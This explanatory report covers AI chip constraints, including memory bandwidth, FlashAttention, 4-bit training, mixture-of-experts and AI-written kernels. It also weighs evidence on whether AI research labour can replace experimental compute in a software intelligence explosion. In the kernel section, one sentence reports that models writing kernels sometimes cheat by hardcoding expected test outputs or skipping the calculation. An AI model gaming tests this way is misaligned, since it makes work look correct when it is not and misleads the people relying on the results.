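| Memory size | How large a model fits, and how many answers a chip can write at once | RL and inference with large models or long answers |
| Memory bandwidth | How fast weights and stored results reach the arithmetic units | Generating text, in RL and inference |
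| Number format | How many bits each number takes, and so how fast the chip calculates and how much it must store and move | Pre-training speed, and memory at every stage |
| Links between chips | How fast chips exchange results | Models spread over many chips |

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) calls an operation compute-bound if arithmetic takes most of the time and memory-bound if moving data does. For example, a chip might perform 1,000 trillion operations a second, roughly the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, and read 3 trillion bytes a second from memory. If it runs a model whose 10 billion parameters take up 20 GB, writing one token needs about two operations per parameter, or 0.02 milliseconds of arithmetic, but reading the parameters takes 6.7 milliseconds. Writing the token is therefore memory-bound, and the arithmetic units are idle 99.7% of the time.

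Pre-training avoids this because the text already exists, so the chip can process 8,000 tokens together and use each weight 8,000 times per reading. It does 160 milliseconds of arithmetic for the same 6.7 milliseconds of reading, not counting the arithmetic needed to compute the weight updates.

When a model writes, it must finish each token before starting the next. A chip can write many answers at once, so that they share each reading of the weights, but each answer needs its own store of intermediate results, the key-value (KV) cache. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares three models whose caches take 70 to 516 KB per token. At 100 KB per token, an answer of 16,000 tokens fills 1.6 GB, and a chip with 80 GB of memory can hold 37 such answers beside the weights. At each step, the chip then spends 26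 milliseconds reading almost all of its memory to do about one millisecond of arithmetic.

### Why RL is short of bandwidth

RL includes both kinds of work, but most of its time goes to generating attempts. In *History Rhymes*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained 32-billion-parameter models and found that, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, generation took 91% of the time in mathematics and 84% in coding. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. Other papers report lower shares. *SortedRL* (2026) puts generation at up to 70% of computational resources with a 16,000-token limit, and *RollPacker* (2025) reports 71% for generation, 7% for scoring and 22% for training on one task. The share also changes during a run as answers get longer. In one of He and colleagues' runs, the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps.

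Suppose generation takes 91% of the time in an RL run and is limited entirely by memory bandwidth, while the other 9% is limited by arithmetic speed. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would make the run 1.83 times as fast, compared with 1.05 times for doubling its arithmetic speed. Pre-training would generally gain more from the faster arithmetic.

Answers of uneven length waste time, because the model can't update until the longest one in the batch is complete. He et al. found that the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. *ReFlow* (2026) describes a common remedy in recent systems, which run generation and training in parallel on separate chips and train the model on attempts by a slightly older version of itself. A laboratory could then buy different chips for the two jobs.

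He and colleagues instead use idle arithmetic capacity to save memory bandwidth. In speculative decoding, a method that needs little computation guesses the next few tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass, reading its memory once. RL makes guessing easy because the model answers the same problems many times and changes only a little in between. In their runs, the model could reuse 75 to 95% of the tokens in its previous answer. Together with better scheduling, this made RL up to 2.6 times as fast as existing systems. Their largest cluster had more than a thousand chips.

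Memory bandwidth is scarce on each chip, but the industry's total supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates, as cited in *KernelGenBench* (2026), that the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips is growing 4.1-fold a year. That is at least as fast as the 3.3-fold annual growth in the stock of chips, although the two estimates may cover different years. RL can therefore keep expanding on more chips even if it uses each chip's arithmetic capacity inefficiently.

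### FlashAttention

FlashAttention is the classic example of an algorithm designed around a chip. In attention, a model compares every token with the tokens before it. The standard program writes the whole table of comparisons to main memory and reads it back, and the table grows with the square of the text's length. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the small memory inside the processor, which on Nvidia's A100 is about ten times as fast as the main memory. It keeps running totals, so it never has to store the whole table. It recalculates the comparisons when a later step of training uses them again.

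Dao and colleagues measured both versions on GPT-2:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but finishes 5.7 times as fast, with the same result. Attention is only part of the work, so the gain for whole models was smaller. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with common software, and BERT-large trained 15% faster than the existing record. Earlier researchers had tried to save time by approximating attention with less arithmetic, but many of their methods ran no faster because most of the time was not spent on arithmetic.

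For a fixed program, chip properties such as arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth are close to perfect complements, because the slowest one limits the program's speed. But researchers can rewrite the program to use more of whatever the chip has plenty of, as FlashAttention and speculative decoding do. Arithmetic and bandwidth are therefore much easier to substitute for each other over a few years of research than in the short run.

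Programmers have to rewrite attention code again when the chips change. The third version of FlashAttention, for example, gets speed-ups from 8-bit numbers that are unavailable on the A100 and older chips, as the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes. For the fourth version, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) had to deal with a new imbalance. Their paper, *FlashAttention-4*, reports that Nvidia's B200 multiplies matrices 2.25 times as fast as the H100, but has no more units for calculating exponentials, which attention also needs, and no more bandwidth to its fast internal memory. Suppose that on the H100 the multiplications and the exponentials each take 10 microseconds and run at the same time. On the B200 the multiplications would take 4.4 microseconds, but the exponentials would still take 10, so attention would be no faster. Nvidia's next chip, the B300, calculates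 exponentials twice as fast, according to *FLAMIA* (2026), which would cut the time to 5 microseconds.

The remaining software gains on a fixed chip look small. The attention code in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) beat FlashAttention-4 on the B200 by 7.3% on average, but was 1.5% slower in one of the four main settings. Even chips of the same generation can need different programs. *MpFA* (2026) explains that attention code for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell chips can't fully exploit the data-centre version, which moves data differently.

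### Training with smaller numbers

Halving the bits in each number halves the memory it needs and, on a chip with the right circuits, at least doubles the speed of arithmetic. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy stayed below 0.25%.

Nvidia has since moved to 4-bit numbers, which have only eight possible magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Its NVFP4 format gives every block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor to make good use of this narrow range. Nvidia's GB200 chips multiply these numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, and its GB300 chips three times as fast. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an Nvidia team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model scored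 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model. Its prediction error ended about 1.5% higher, and it did somewhat worse at coding (56.7 against 59.5), a gap the team suspects is noise.

Rounding is the main difficulty. Ordinary rounding always turns a training update of 2.2 into 2, and the error builds up over many steps. The Nvidia team rounded such values at random, so that 2.2 became 3 a fifth of the time and the average stayed at 2.2. Linear layers do most of the arithmetic, and the team kept 16% of them in 16-bit numbers. Training broke down when all the linear layers used 4 bits.

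These exceptions reduce the benefit. If 70% of training time goes to multiplications that can move from 8 to 4 bits, doubling their speed makes training 1.5 times as fast, and tripling it, 1.9 times. The 70% is illustrative, because the Nvidia team studied accuracy and did not report the speed of its runs. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compares several recipes for 4-bit training, leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs or for post-training.

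Low-precision number formats lose much of their advantage on chips that weren't designed for them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores most of its weights in 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the model on older AMD chips, which have no 4-bit circuits and must unpack and rescale the weights before using them. These extra steps became a large part of the total work. On current chips, the format mainly saves memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the model multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit inputs, which current chips do no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, although future chips could do this arithmetic a third more efficiently.

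### Mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token to only a few of its many small networks, called experts, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer parameters but uses all of them for every token.

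This reduces arithmetic but requires more memory and more communication between chips. The chips have to store all 671 billion parameters, and each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. DeepSeek trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with export rules. The links between chips in the same eight-chip server run at 400 GB a second instead of the H100's 900, and the links between servers are about four times slower still.

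DeepSeek changed the model to suit these links. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, which could sit in eight different servers, so its data could cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The data crosses the slow network once per server, and the faster internal links pass it on, which cuts the worst-case slow traffic by at least half. Communication still occupied up to 20 of the processors on each chip, which moved data instead of training the model.

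Mixture-of-experts models also need many users, or many RL attempts, at once to use chips efficiently. With 32 tokens in progress, each of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts serves one token on average, so a chip reads an expert's weights from memory to process a single token. It takes about 1,000 tokens in progress to give each expert 32. A lone user who accepts slow answers can still benefit. Zhao and colleagues report that the whole model runs at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server that costs about \$10,000 and has one consumer graphics chip.

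### Larger groups of linked chips

Most servers used to link eight chips tightly. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system links 72, which helps large models most. A linked group has to hold one copy of the model, and the rest of its memory can hold the KV caches of answers in progress. If reading memory limits the speed, room for more caches helps because each reading of the model's weights can serve more answers.

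| Model size at 8 bits per parameter | Memory left per chip, group of 8 | Memory left per chip, group of 72 | Gain in answers per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion parameters | 138 GB | 193 GB | 1.4-fold |
| 1 trillion | 75 GB | 186 GB | 2.5-fold |
| 1.5 trillion | 12.5 GB | 179 GB | 14-fold |

The smallest model gains little from running on 72 chips instead of eight. The largest barely fits on eight, which leaves memory for only a few answers at a time, so almost all memory reads go to loading weights that few answers share. Moving it to 72 chips cuts the cost of running it by a factor of about 14. This estimate ignores the time spent moving data between chips.

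Zhao and colleagues calculate that if DeepSeek-V3's experts exchange data at 50 GB a second per chip, the speed of the older network, the model can generate at most 67 tokens a second for each answer. Over the GB200 NVL72's links, at 900 GB a second, the limit is about 1,200. An answer of 16,000 tokens would then take 13 seconds instead of four minutes. The researchers stress that the second limit is purely theoretical. It holds only if communication is the only constraint, which almost certainly stops being true before speeds get that high.

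Cheaper generation also makes RL on large models more affordable. Epoch AI sees the expense of such RL as one reason GPT-4.5 was not given reasoning training, and cheaper generation would have removed that obstacle. A hardware change that does little for pre-training can therefore still raise the value of a large pre-trained model.

Developers also redesign models to need less memory and computation. At a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and its KV cache is a tenth the size. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek made efficient inference a main design goal from the start and merged the steps of most layers into 11 small programs when generating text.

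### The hardware lottery

A method can win out because it suits the available chips, even when another method is better. Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is named after this effect and uses early computer history to show how good ideas can look like failures on the wrong machines. Hooker expects the problem to grow as chips become more specialised, because specialisation makes unusual ideas harder to try.

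Suppose a new type of model needs a third of the arithmetic of a transformer, but runs at 10% of a chip's top speed where a transformer runs at 50%. The new model takes 1.7 times as long as the transformer, so a laboratory that tests it will probably reject it. On a chip that ran it at 50% of top speed, it would be three times as fast as the transformer, but chip makers have little reason to build such a chip for a method that nobody uses. Complementarity between chips and methods speeds up progress with established methods but makes it harder to switch to new ones.

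DeepSeek's engineers invented LogFMT, a number format for data in transit between chips. In tests on models with around 7 billion parameters, the 8-bit version trained more accurately than the standard 8-bit formats. But DeepSeek dropped the format because the H800 chip is slow at the logarithms and exponentials it requires, and converting the numbers could make communication take 50 to 100% longer.

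The hardware lottery may also have favoured transformers, because LSTMs read one token at a time, which keeps a modern chip less busy. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of the two counted only operations, so it left out this difference. Transformers still did better, so their success wasn't due only to the hardware.

Hooker's essay doesn't measure how much the hardware lottery has slowed progress. Some of the damage is reversible, because AI developers and chip makers both adapt. DeepSeek-V4 no longer limits how many servers a token's experts can occupy, after DeepSeek reorganised how it splits work between chips. Nvidia's newest chips handle the block scale factors of low-precision training in hardware, which Zhao and colleagues cite as the kind of support they want. But chip makers mostly respond to methods that large customers already use, so their changes do little for ideas that nobody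 has scaled up yet.

### AI in chip design

AI systems can also improve chips. Google's best-known attempt is AlphaChip, which uses RL to place large circuit blocks on a chip. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on power, speed and area. Google says it has used the method for several generations of its AI chips, the TPUs.

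Outside researchers disputed the result. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique, usually did better. Google's team replied that the test had left out pre-training on earlier layouts and used far less compute. Critics answered that Google had not released the chip designs it pre-trained on. The disagreement is partly about how much RL depends on pre-training, and outsiders can't resolve it without those designs. Google's use of the layouts in real products shows that they are good enough to manufacture, but not how they compare with layouts from other tools.

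AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, works on code. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. A language model proposes changes, the evaluator tests them, and the next round builds on the best working programs. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. This made the kernel, the small program that runs the operation on the chip, 23% faster on average. AlphaEvolve also found redundant logic to remove from a TPU arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised.

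Google DeepMind said in 2025 that the faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The 23% speed-up saved 19% of the operation's running time, so the operation must have accounted for about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5%. The 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a large run, but a developer would need similar gains across many kernels to change the pace of progress.

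### Kernels written by models

Many teams now use language models to write kernels, which suit automatic search because a computer can check whether a kernel's output is correct and measure how fast it runs. *Kernel-Smith* (2026), for example, applies AlphaEvolve's approach to graphics chips and feeds the results of each test run back to the model.

Reported speedups depend heavily on the baseline. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents wrote a kernel for the B200 that picks out the most relevant tokens in sparse attention. It ran 1,101 times as fast as a plain version in PyTorch, a standard programming library. Much of that speedup reflects how slow the plain version was, since FlashInfer, a library of fast kernels, was already 52 times as fast. The agents' kernel was still 21 times as fast as FlashInfer's, with no code written by hand. Producing it took 414 million tokens, or roughly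 \$2,000 at an assumed price of \$5 per million.

More routine tests show smaller gains. *LLM4LLM* (2026) collects results on part of KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing problems. Several systems averaged 1.2 to 2.7 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch. One of them wrote correct kernels for 99% of the problems on the A100, but only 66% ran faster than PyTorch and only 8% ran at least twice as fast. *LLM4LLM* also warns that models sometimes cheat by writing the expected test outputs into the code or skipping the calculation.

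Making kernels easier to write could weaken the hardware lottery, because unusual chips often fail for lack of software. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) lists projects that write kernels for specialised chips, including KernelEvolve at Meta. But better software can't add circuits that a chip lacks, as the AMD example shows.

Better kernels and scheduling can't push a chip past its top speed. DeepSeek-V3's training ran at about 44% of the H800's maximum speed for 16-bit arithmetic. By that standard, perfect kernels and scheduling could have made it at most 2.3 times as fast, and nine successive gains of 10% would use up that room. The real limit was higher, up to about 4.6 times, because most of the work used 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast. RL may have more room for speedups, since He and colleagues found that a leading system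 left over 46% of chip capacity idle, not counting arithmetic units that were waiting for memory.

Gains from better chips and better algorithms aren't limited by the current chip's maximum speed, because a better chip raises that maximum and a better algorithm achieves more with the same number of operations. But a faster kernel can be used as soon as it passes its tests, while an improved circuit has no effect until the next chip is manufactured.

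## Whether research labour can replace experimental compute

Researchers improve training methods by thinking of changes and testing them, which requires chips. If AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers, a laboratory would soon have far more ideas than its existing chips could test. How much faster the laboratory would progress depends on how well extra research labour, human or AI, can make up for scarce experimental compute.

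### Saving compute on trial runs

A laboratory can often learn the same thing from fewer or smaller runs. Suppose it has 100 ideas and a full trial of each takes one unit of compute, so testing them all takes 100 units. If the laboratory instead tests every idea at a hundredth of full size, starts full trials of only the best ten, and stops eight of those a tenth of the way through, it uses 1 + 0.8 + 2 = 3.8 units. Better judgement about what to try also saves compute. If one idea in 10 works for an excellent researcher and one in 50 for an average one, the excellent researcher needs a fifth as many trials for each success.

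These savings are limited because the laboratory would want a full trial of the winner even if small tests were perfect, so it could never use less than one unit. Small tests can also understate the value of some methods, such as the transformer, whose full advantage appears only in large runs.

Experiments also take time. Ho and Whitfill (2025) remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many copies of the celebrated AI researcher Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. If each round of experiments takes a month and builds on the last, only 12 rounds fit into a year, however many researchers there are.

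Tom Davidson sets out the sceptics' main argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). New ideas keep getting harder to find, so once a laboratory has made its experiments as compute-efficient as it can, progress on a fixed stock of chips must slow.

A simple model shows how much a one-off saving speeds up progress. Suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to research effort divided by the efficiency already reached, which corresponds to a return to research of one. If better experiments permanently raise research effort tenfold, efficiency at first grows ten times as fast. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, its growth rate is back to its original level and still falling, as the sceptics expect. But if efficiency was tripling every year beforehand, that tenfold gain takes about ten months instead of just over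 two years.

### An estimate from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from how strongly laboratories' compute per researcher responded to relative prices. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek covering 2014 to 2024. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database. Wages came from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

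Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and companies bought so much more of it that the share of wages in research costs fell, as happens when two inputs are gross substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) from the 27 yearly observations. At that elasticity, a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages leads a company to use about 380 times as much compute per researcher.

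However, a trial run that was informative for a small model may not be informative for one a thousand times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}.$$

$K$ is research compute and $T$ is training compute. The factor $x$ reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can extrapolate from a run one-thousandth the size of the frontier model, $x$ is 1,000.

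The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. The falling share of wages here suggests that research labour and experimental compute are gross complements, since companies spent a growing share of their money on the input that was becoming relatively more expensive. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

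### When progress would feed on itself

The difference between the two estimates matters a great deal for whether AI researchers could set off a software intelligence explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this means that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises without limit while the stock of chips stays fixed. Efficiency $A$ improves according to

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K,L)^{\lambda},$$

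where $\dot{A}$ is the improvement per unit of time, $\theta$ is a constant and $F$ is the CES function of research compute and labour. If $\phi$ is below one, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. If $\lambda$ is below one, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of discovery, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.

Once AI systems can fully replace human researchers, labour becomes

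$$L = H + \frac{A K_{\text{inf}}}{c},$$

where $H$ is the number of human researchers, $K_{\text{inf}}$ is inference compute and $c$ is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. Better algorithms therefore provide more researchers, who find better algorithms. The condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In the example below, $\phi$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.7, and compute has a weight $\gamma$ of two thirds.

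| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | Left-hand side in the example | Explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | $\phi+\lambda>1$ | 1.2 | Yes |
| Exactly 1 | $\phi+(1-\gamma)\lambda>1$ | 0.73 | No |
| Below 1 | $\phi>1$ | 0.5 | No |

When $\sigma$ is below one, fixed compute caps research effort, so an explosion requires discoveries to get easier as they accumulate. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

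### What the estimates can bear

The estimate of −0.10 has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Since $E$, the number of near-frontier experiments, depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, this assumption gives it the same value in every observation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

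The estimated elasticity has little to do with experiments. The regression explains the logarithm of research compute per employee by relative prices and the logarithm of training compute. Research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, so training compute appears on both sides. The estimated elasticity is therefore minus the coefficient on relative prices in a regression that explains the logarithm of staff numbers by the same variables. A value near zero means that, at a given level of training compute, staff numbers hardly varied with the price of labour relative to compute.

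A hypothetical example shows how much the true number of experiments could matter. Suppose a company's staff grows tenfold while the price of a near-frontier experiment rises a thousandfold relative to wages.

| Number of near-frontier experiments | Experiments per researcher | Implied elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | Unchanged | 0 |
| Stays constant | Falls 10-fold | 0.33 |
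| Falls tenfold | Falls 100-fold | 0.67 |
| Falls 100-fold | Falls 1,000-fold | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu's assumption corresponds to the second row, but the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has probably changed over time. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer of these experiments than ten years ago. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold, the number falls about 22-fold in a decade. This decline need not apply to a leading laboratory, which may have bought a growing share of the world's chips.

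The number of full-sized experiments OpenAI can afford, meaning experiments as large as the final training run of its newest flagship model, seems to have risen recently. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research and development compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the final run for its flagship model probably shrank. If compute did not become more expensive, the number of such experiments it could afford therefore nearly doubled or rose even more.

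The estimate of 2.58 is less fragile but still weak. It uses the same invented series for research compute, and it depends on how prices are calculated. With an adjusted price of compute, the elasticity falls to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar, but this one moves the estimate from clear substitutes to slight complements. With data only from 2020 onwards, the elasticity is 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with either substitutes or complements.

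Companies also had reasons other than price to buy more compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and compute per researcher rises 380-fold. If companies would have raised it 38-fold at unchanged prices because they discovered that larger models work better, the price change caused only the remaining tenfold rise, and the true elasticity of substitution is one.

Even a perfect estimate from this period would describe companies that were adding compute faster than staff. Automated research would instead add a great deal of labour to a limited stock of chips. The CES function assumes the same elasticity in both directions, but these data don't test that assumption. A laboratory might easily find uses for more chips per researcher but struggle to use a thousand times more researchers per chip.

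### How much compute goes to experiments

The one-third ratio matches reports that OpenAI spent \$3 billion on training compute and \$1 billion on research compute in 2024. But Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI actually spent about \$2 billion on research compute that year, because the \$1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI's accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI doesn't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so it combined the two into \$5 billion of research and development compute.

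It then estimated the final training runs separately, including 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days to train GPT-4.5. A middling case of 65,000 chips for 120 days, at \$2 per chip-hour, costs about \$375 million. All of the final runs together came to about \$500 million, or a tenth of the total. (The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year.)

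On this reading, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other development work as on its final runs, not a third as much. If the true ratio were nine at every company in every year, Whitfill and Wu's elasticities would stay the same, because multiplying research compute by a constant changes only the constant in the regression. Only changes in the ratio over time would affect the elasticities, and we can't tell from one year's figures whether the ratio changed.

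Denain and Wu's estimates imply that the ratio was about seven at Z.ai and three and a half at MiniMax, although Z.ai spent \$216 million and MiniMax \$141 million on research and development compute, far less than OpenAI. MiniMax's ratio is lower largely because of Hailuo, its family of video models. Excluding Hailuo's final runs raises the ratio to about seven, but that figure still includes Hailuo's development costs.

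Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what works by reading papers, hearing rumours, or training on the outputs of leading models. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. Copying replaces a company's own experimental compute with knowledge from experiments that another company ran. AI researchers at the frontier would have nobody to copy. Z.ai's ratio doesn't fit the pattern, and Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive.

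Ho and Whitfill estimate compute's contribution to research from its share of research spending. They guess that this share is 59 to 75%, with the rest going to researchers, and use two thirds as their central value. If the elasticity of substitution is one, a hundredfold increase in research labour with compute held fixed multiplies research effort by only $100^{1/3}$, or about 4.6.

The same share affects their estimate of the return to research. From 2022 to 2025, they put OpenAI's annual growth at 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff in natural logarithms, which means roughly 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold. They assume that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a growth rate of 1.1. The return is then

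$$\frac{1.1}{0.67\times1.3+0.33\times0.85}\approx0.95.$$

That figure is close to one, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if all research inputs grow in step with efficiency. If only labour grows this way, and the elasticity of substitution is one, the return falls by two thirds to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates use the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central values are above one, but the same correction brings them below one too.

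### How soon a bottleneck would bind

Davidson thinks compute probably wouldn't stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages. Sceptics often borrow estimates of the elasticity of substitution from other industries. Epoch AI, for example, cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson says such estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87 and typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Automated research could change that ratio by a factor of thousands.

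He also asks what each elasticity would imply if a laboratory had unlimited, extremely capable AI researchers and today's chips. He calculates the maximum speed-up with equal weights on labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of compute's share suggests a weight of two thirds on compute instead, which lowers the maximum considerably:

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up, equal weights | Maximum speed-up, two thirds on compute |
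|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.89 | 325 | 30 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | none | none |

After considering the savings available and talking to AI researchers, Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible. He therefore concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. If compute has two thirds of the weight, a thirtyfold speed-up requires an elasticity of at least about 0.89. Whitfill and Wu found the same value with their adjusted prices, but their data are too weak for the match to mean much. Davidson's conclusion rests almost entirely on his judgement about the maximum speed-up, and he accepts that a sceptic could say the maximum is low.

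If Davidson is right, the compute bottleneck matters little at first. With equal weights on labour and compute, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research sixfold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 and tenfold at an elasticity of one. The gap is much larger for a 100,000-fold increase in labour, which speeds up research 20-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 316-fold at an elasticity of one.

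Estimates from other industries also measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. The omission seems a real weakness, since researchers with better judgement need fewer trial runs. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. But eight people's guesses are weak evidence, and none of them has worked in a laboratory where everyone is that good.

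Davidson's most important argument is that research depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run, which is not fixed by its compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. Research labour and experiments then both grow with efficiency, so research effort grows whatever the elasticity of substitution. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for an explosion becomes $\phi+\lambda>1$ in every case, and Ho and Whitfill's reduction by two thirds no longer applies. Their estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI would still fall just short of the threshold, but the uncertainty is far larger than the gap.

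The argument fails if researchers need experiments near the frontier. Better algorithms make the frontier model more capable as well as the test models, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* takes the more cautious approach of holding experimental compute constant and letting only research labour grow with software quality.

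Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed as they became scarcer over the past decade. This is a good argument against very strong complementarity, but a weaker one against a moderate bottleneck. Rapid growth in the number of researchers could have hidden a slowdown, as could growing training runs, which brought out the benefits of methods that work best at large scale.

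Laboratories could also turn to research that needs few large experiments, such as building better tools for existing models or improving data. Davidson thinks a bottleneck would have to block all these routes to stop progress. A sceptic can answer that the routes needing the least experimental compute may also run out soonest. For example, there is little left to gain from faster kernels once a chip nears its top speed.

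Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. A much smaller acceleration would still matter, and could happen even if the elasticity is well below one.

### Testing it directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data. Counts of language model papers miss ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that transformers took from computer vision. Figures for a laboratory's staff and chips miss academic work. For output, researchers have only an average rate of progress.

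They propose experiments instead:

- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much they improve the algorithms. If those with small budgets do nearly as well, compute is less of a bottleneck.
- Test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can save compute by running small tests.
- Vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much progress comes from better data. If most of it does, a software intelligence explosion may be less likely.

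Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour in experiments that vary labour and compute. This would be cheaper and would allow much larger changes in labour, since a laboratory could run a hundred times as many agents for a trial but would not hire that many more people.

Adding AI agents while holding experimental compute fixed would help a lot with measuring how well research labour substitutes for compute. Suppose compute has two thirds of the weight and labour grows a hundredfold. Research output then rises 16-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 2, but only 1.5-fold if it is 0.5. Even elasticities of 1.1 and 0.9 would give increases of 5.8-fold and 3.6-fold, which a reasonably large experiment might tell apart. The inference compute that runs the agents would have to be separate from the experimental compute, or the trial would change both inputs at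 once. A hundred copies of one model may also have similar ideas, in which case the result would understate what a more varied group could do.

A short experiment could also make compute look like more of a bottleneck than it is. Davidson notes that economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. A team suddenly given a hundred agents, for example, may waste most of them in the first week. Ho and Whitfill add that testing methods at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. A commenter on their essay doubts that such experiments are feasible and would prefer to study what stops AI systems from doing real research tasks.

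Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure the elasticity. In September 2026, a group that included both of them still listed randomised amounts of labour and compute among the data it wanted from AI companies.

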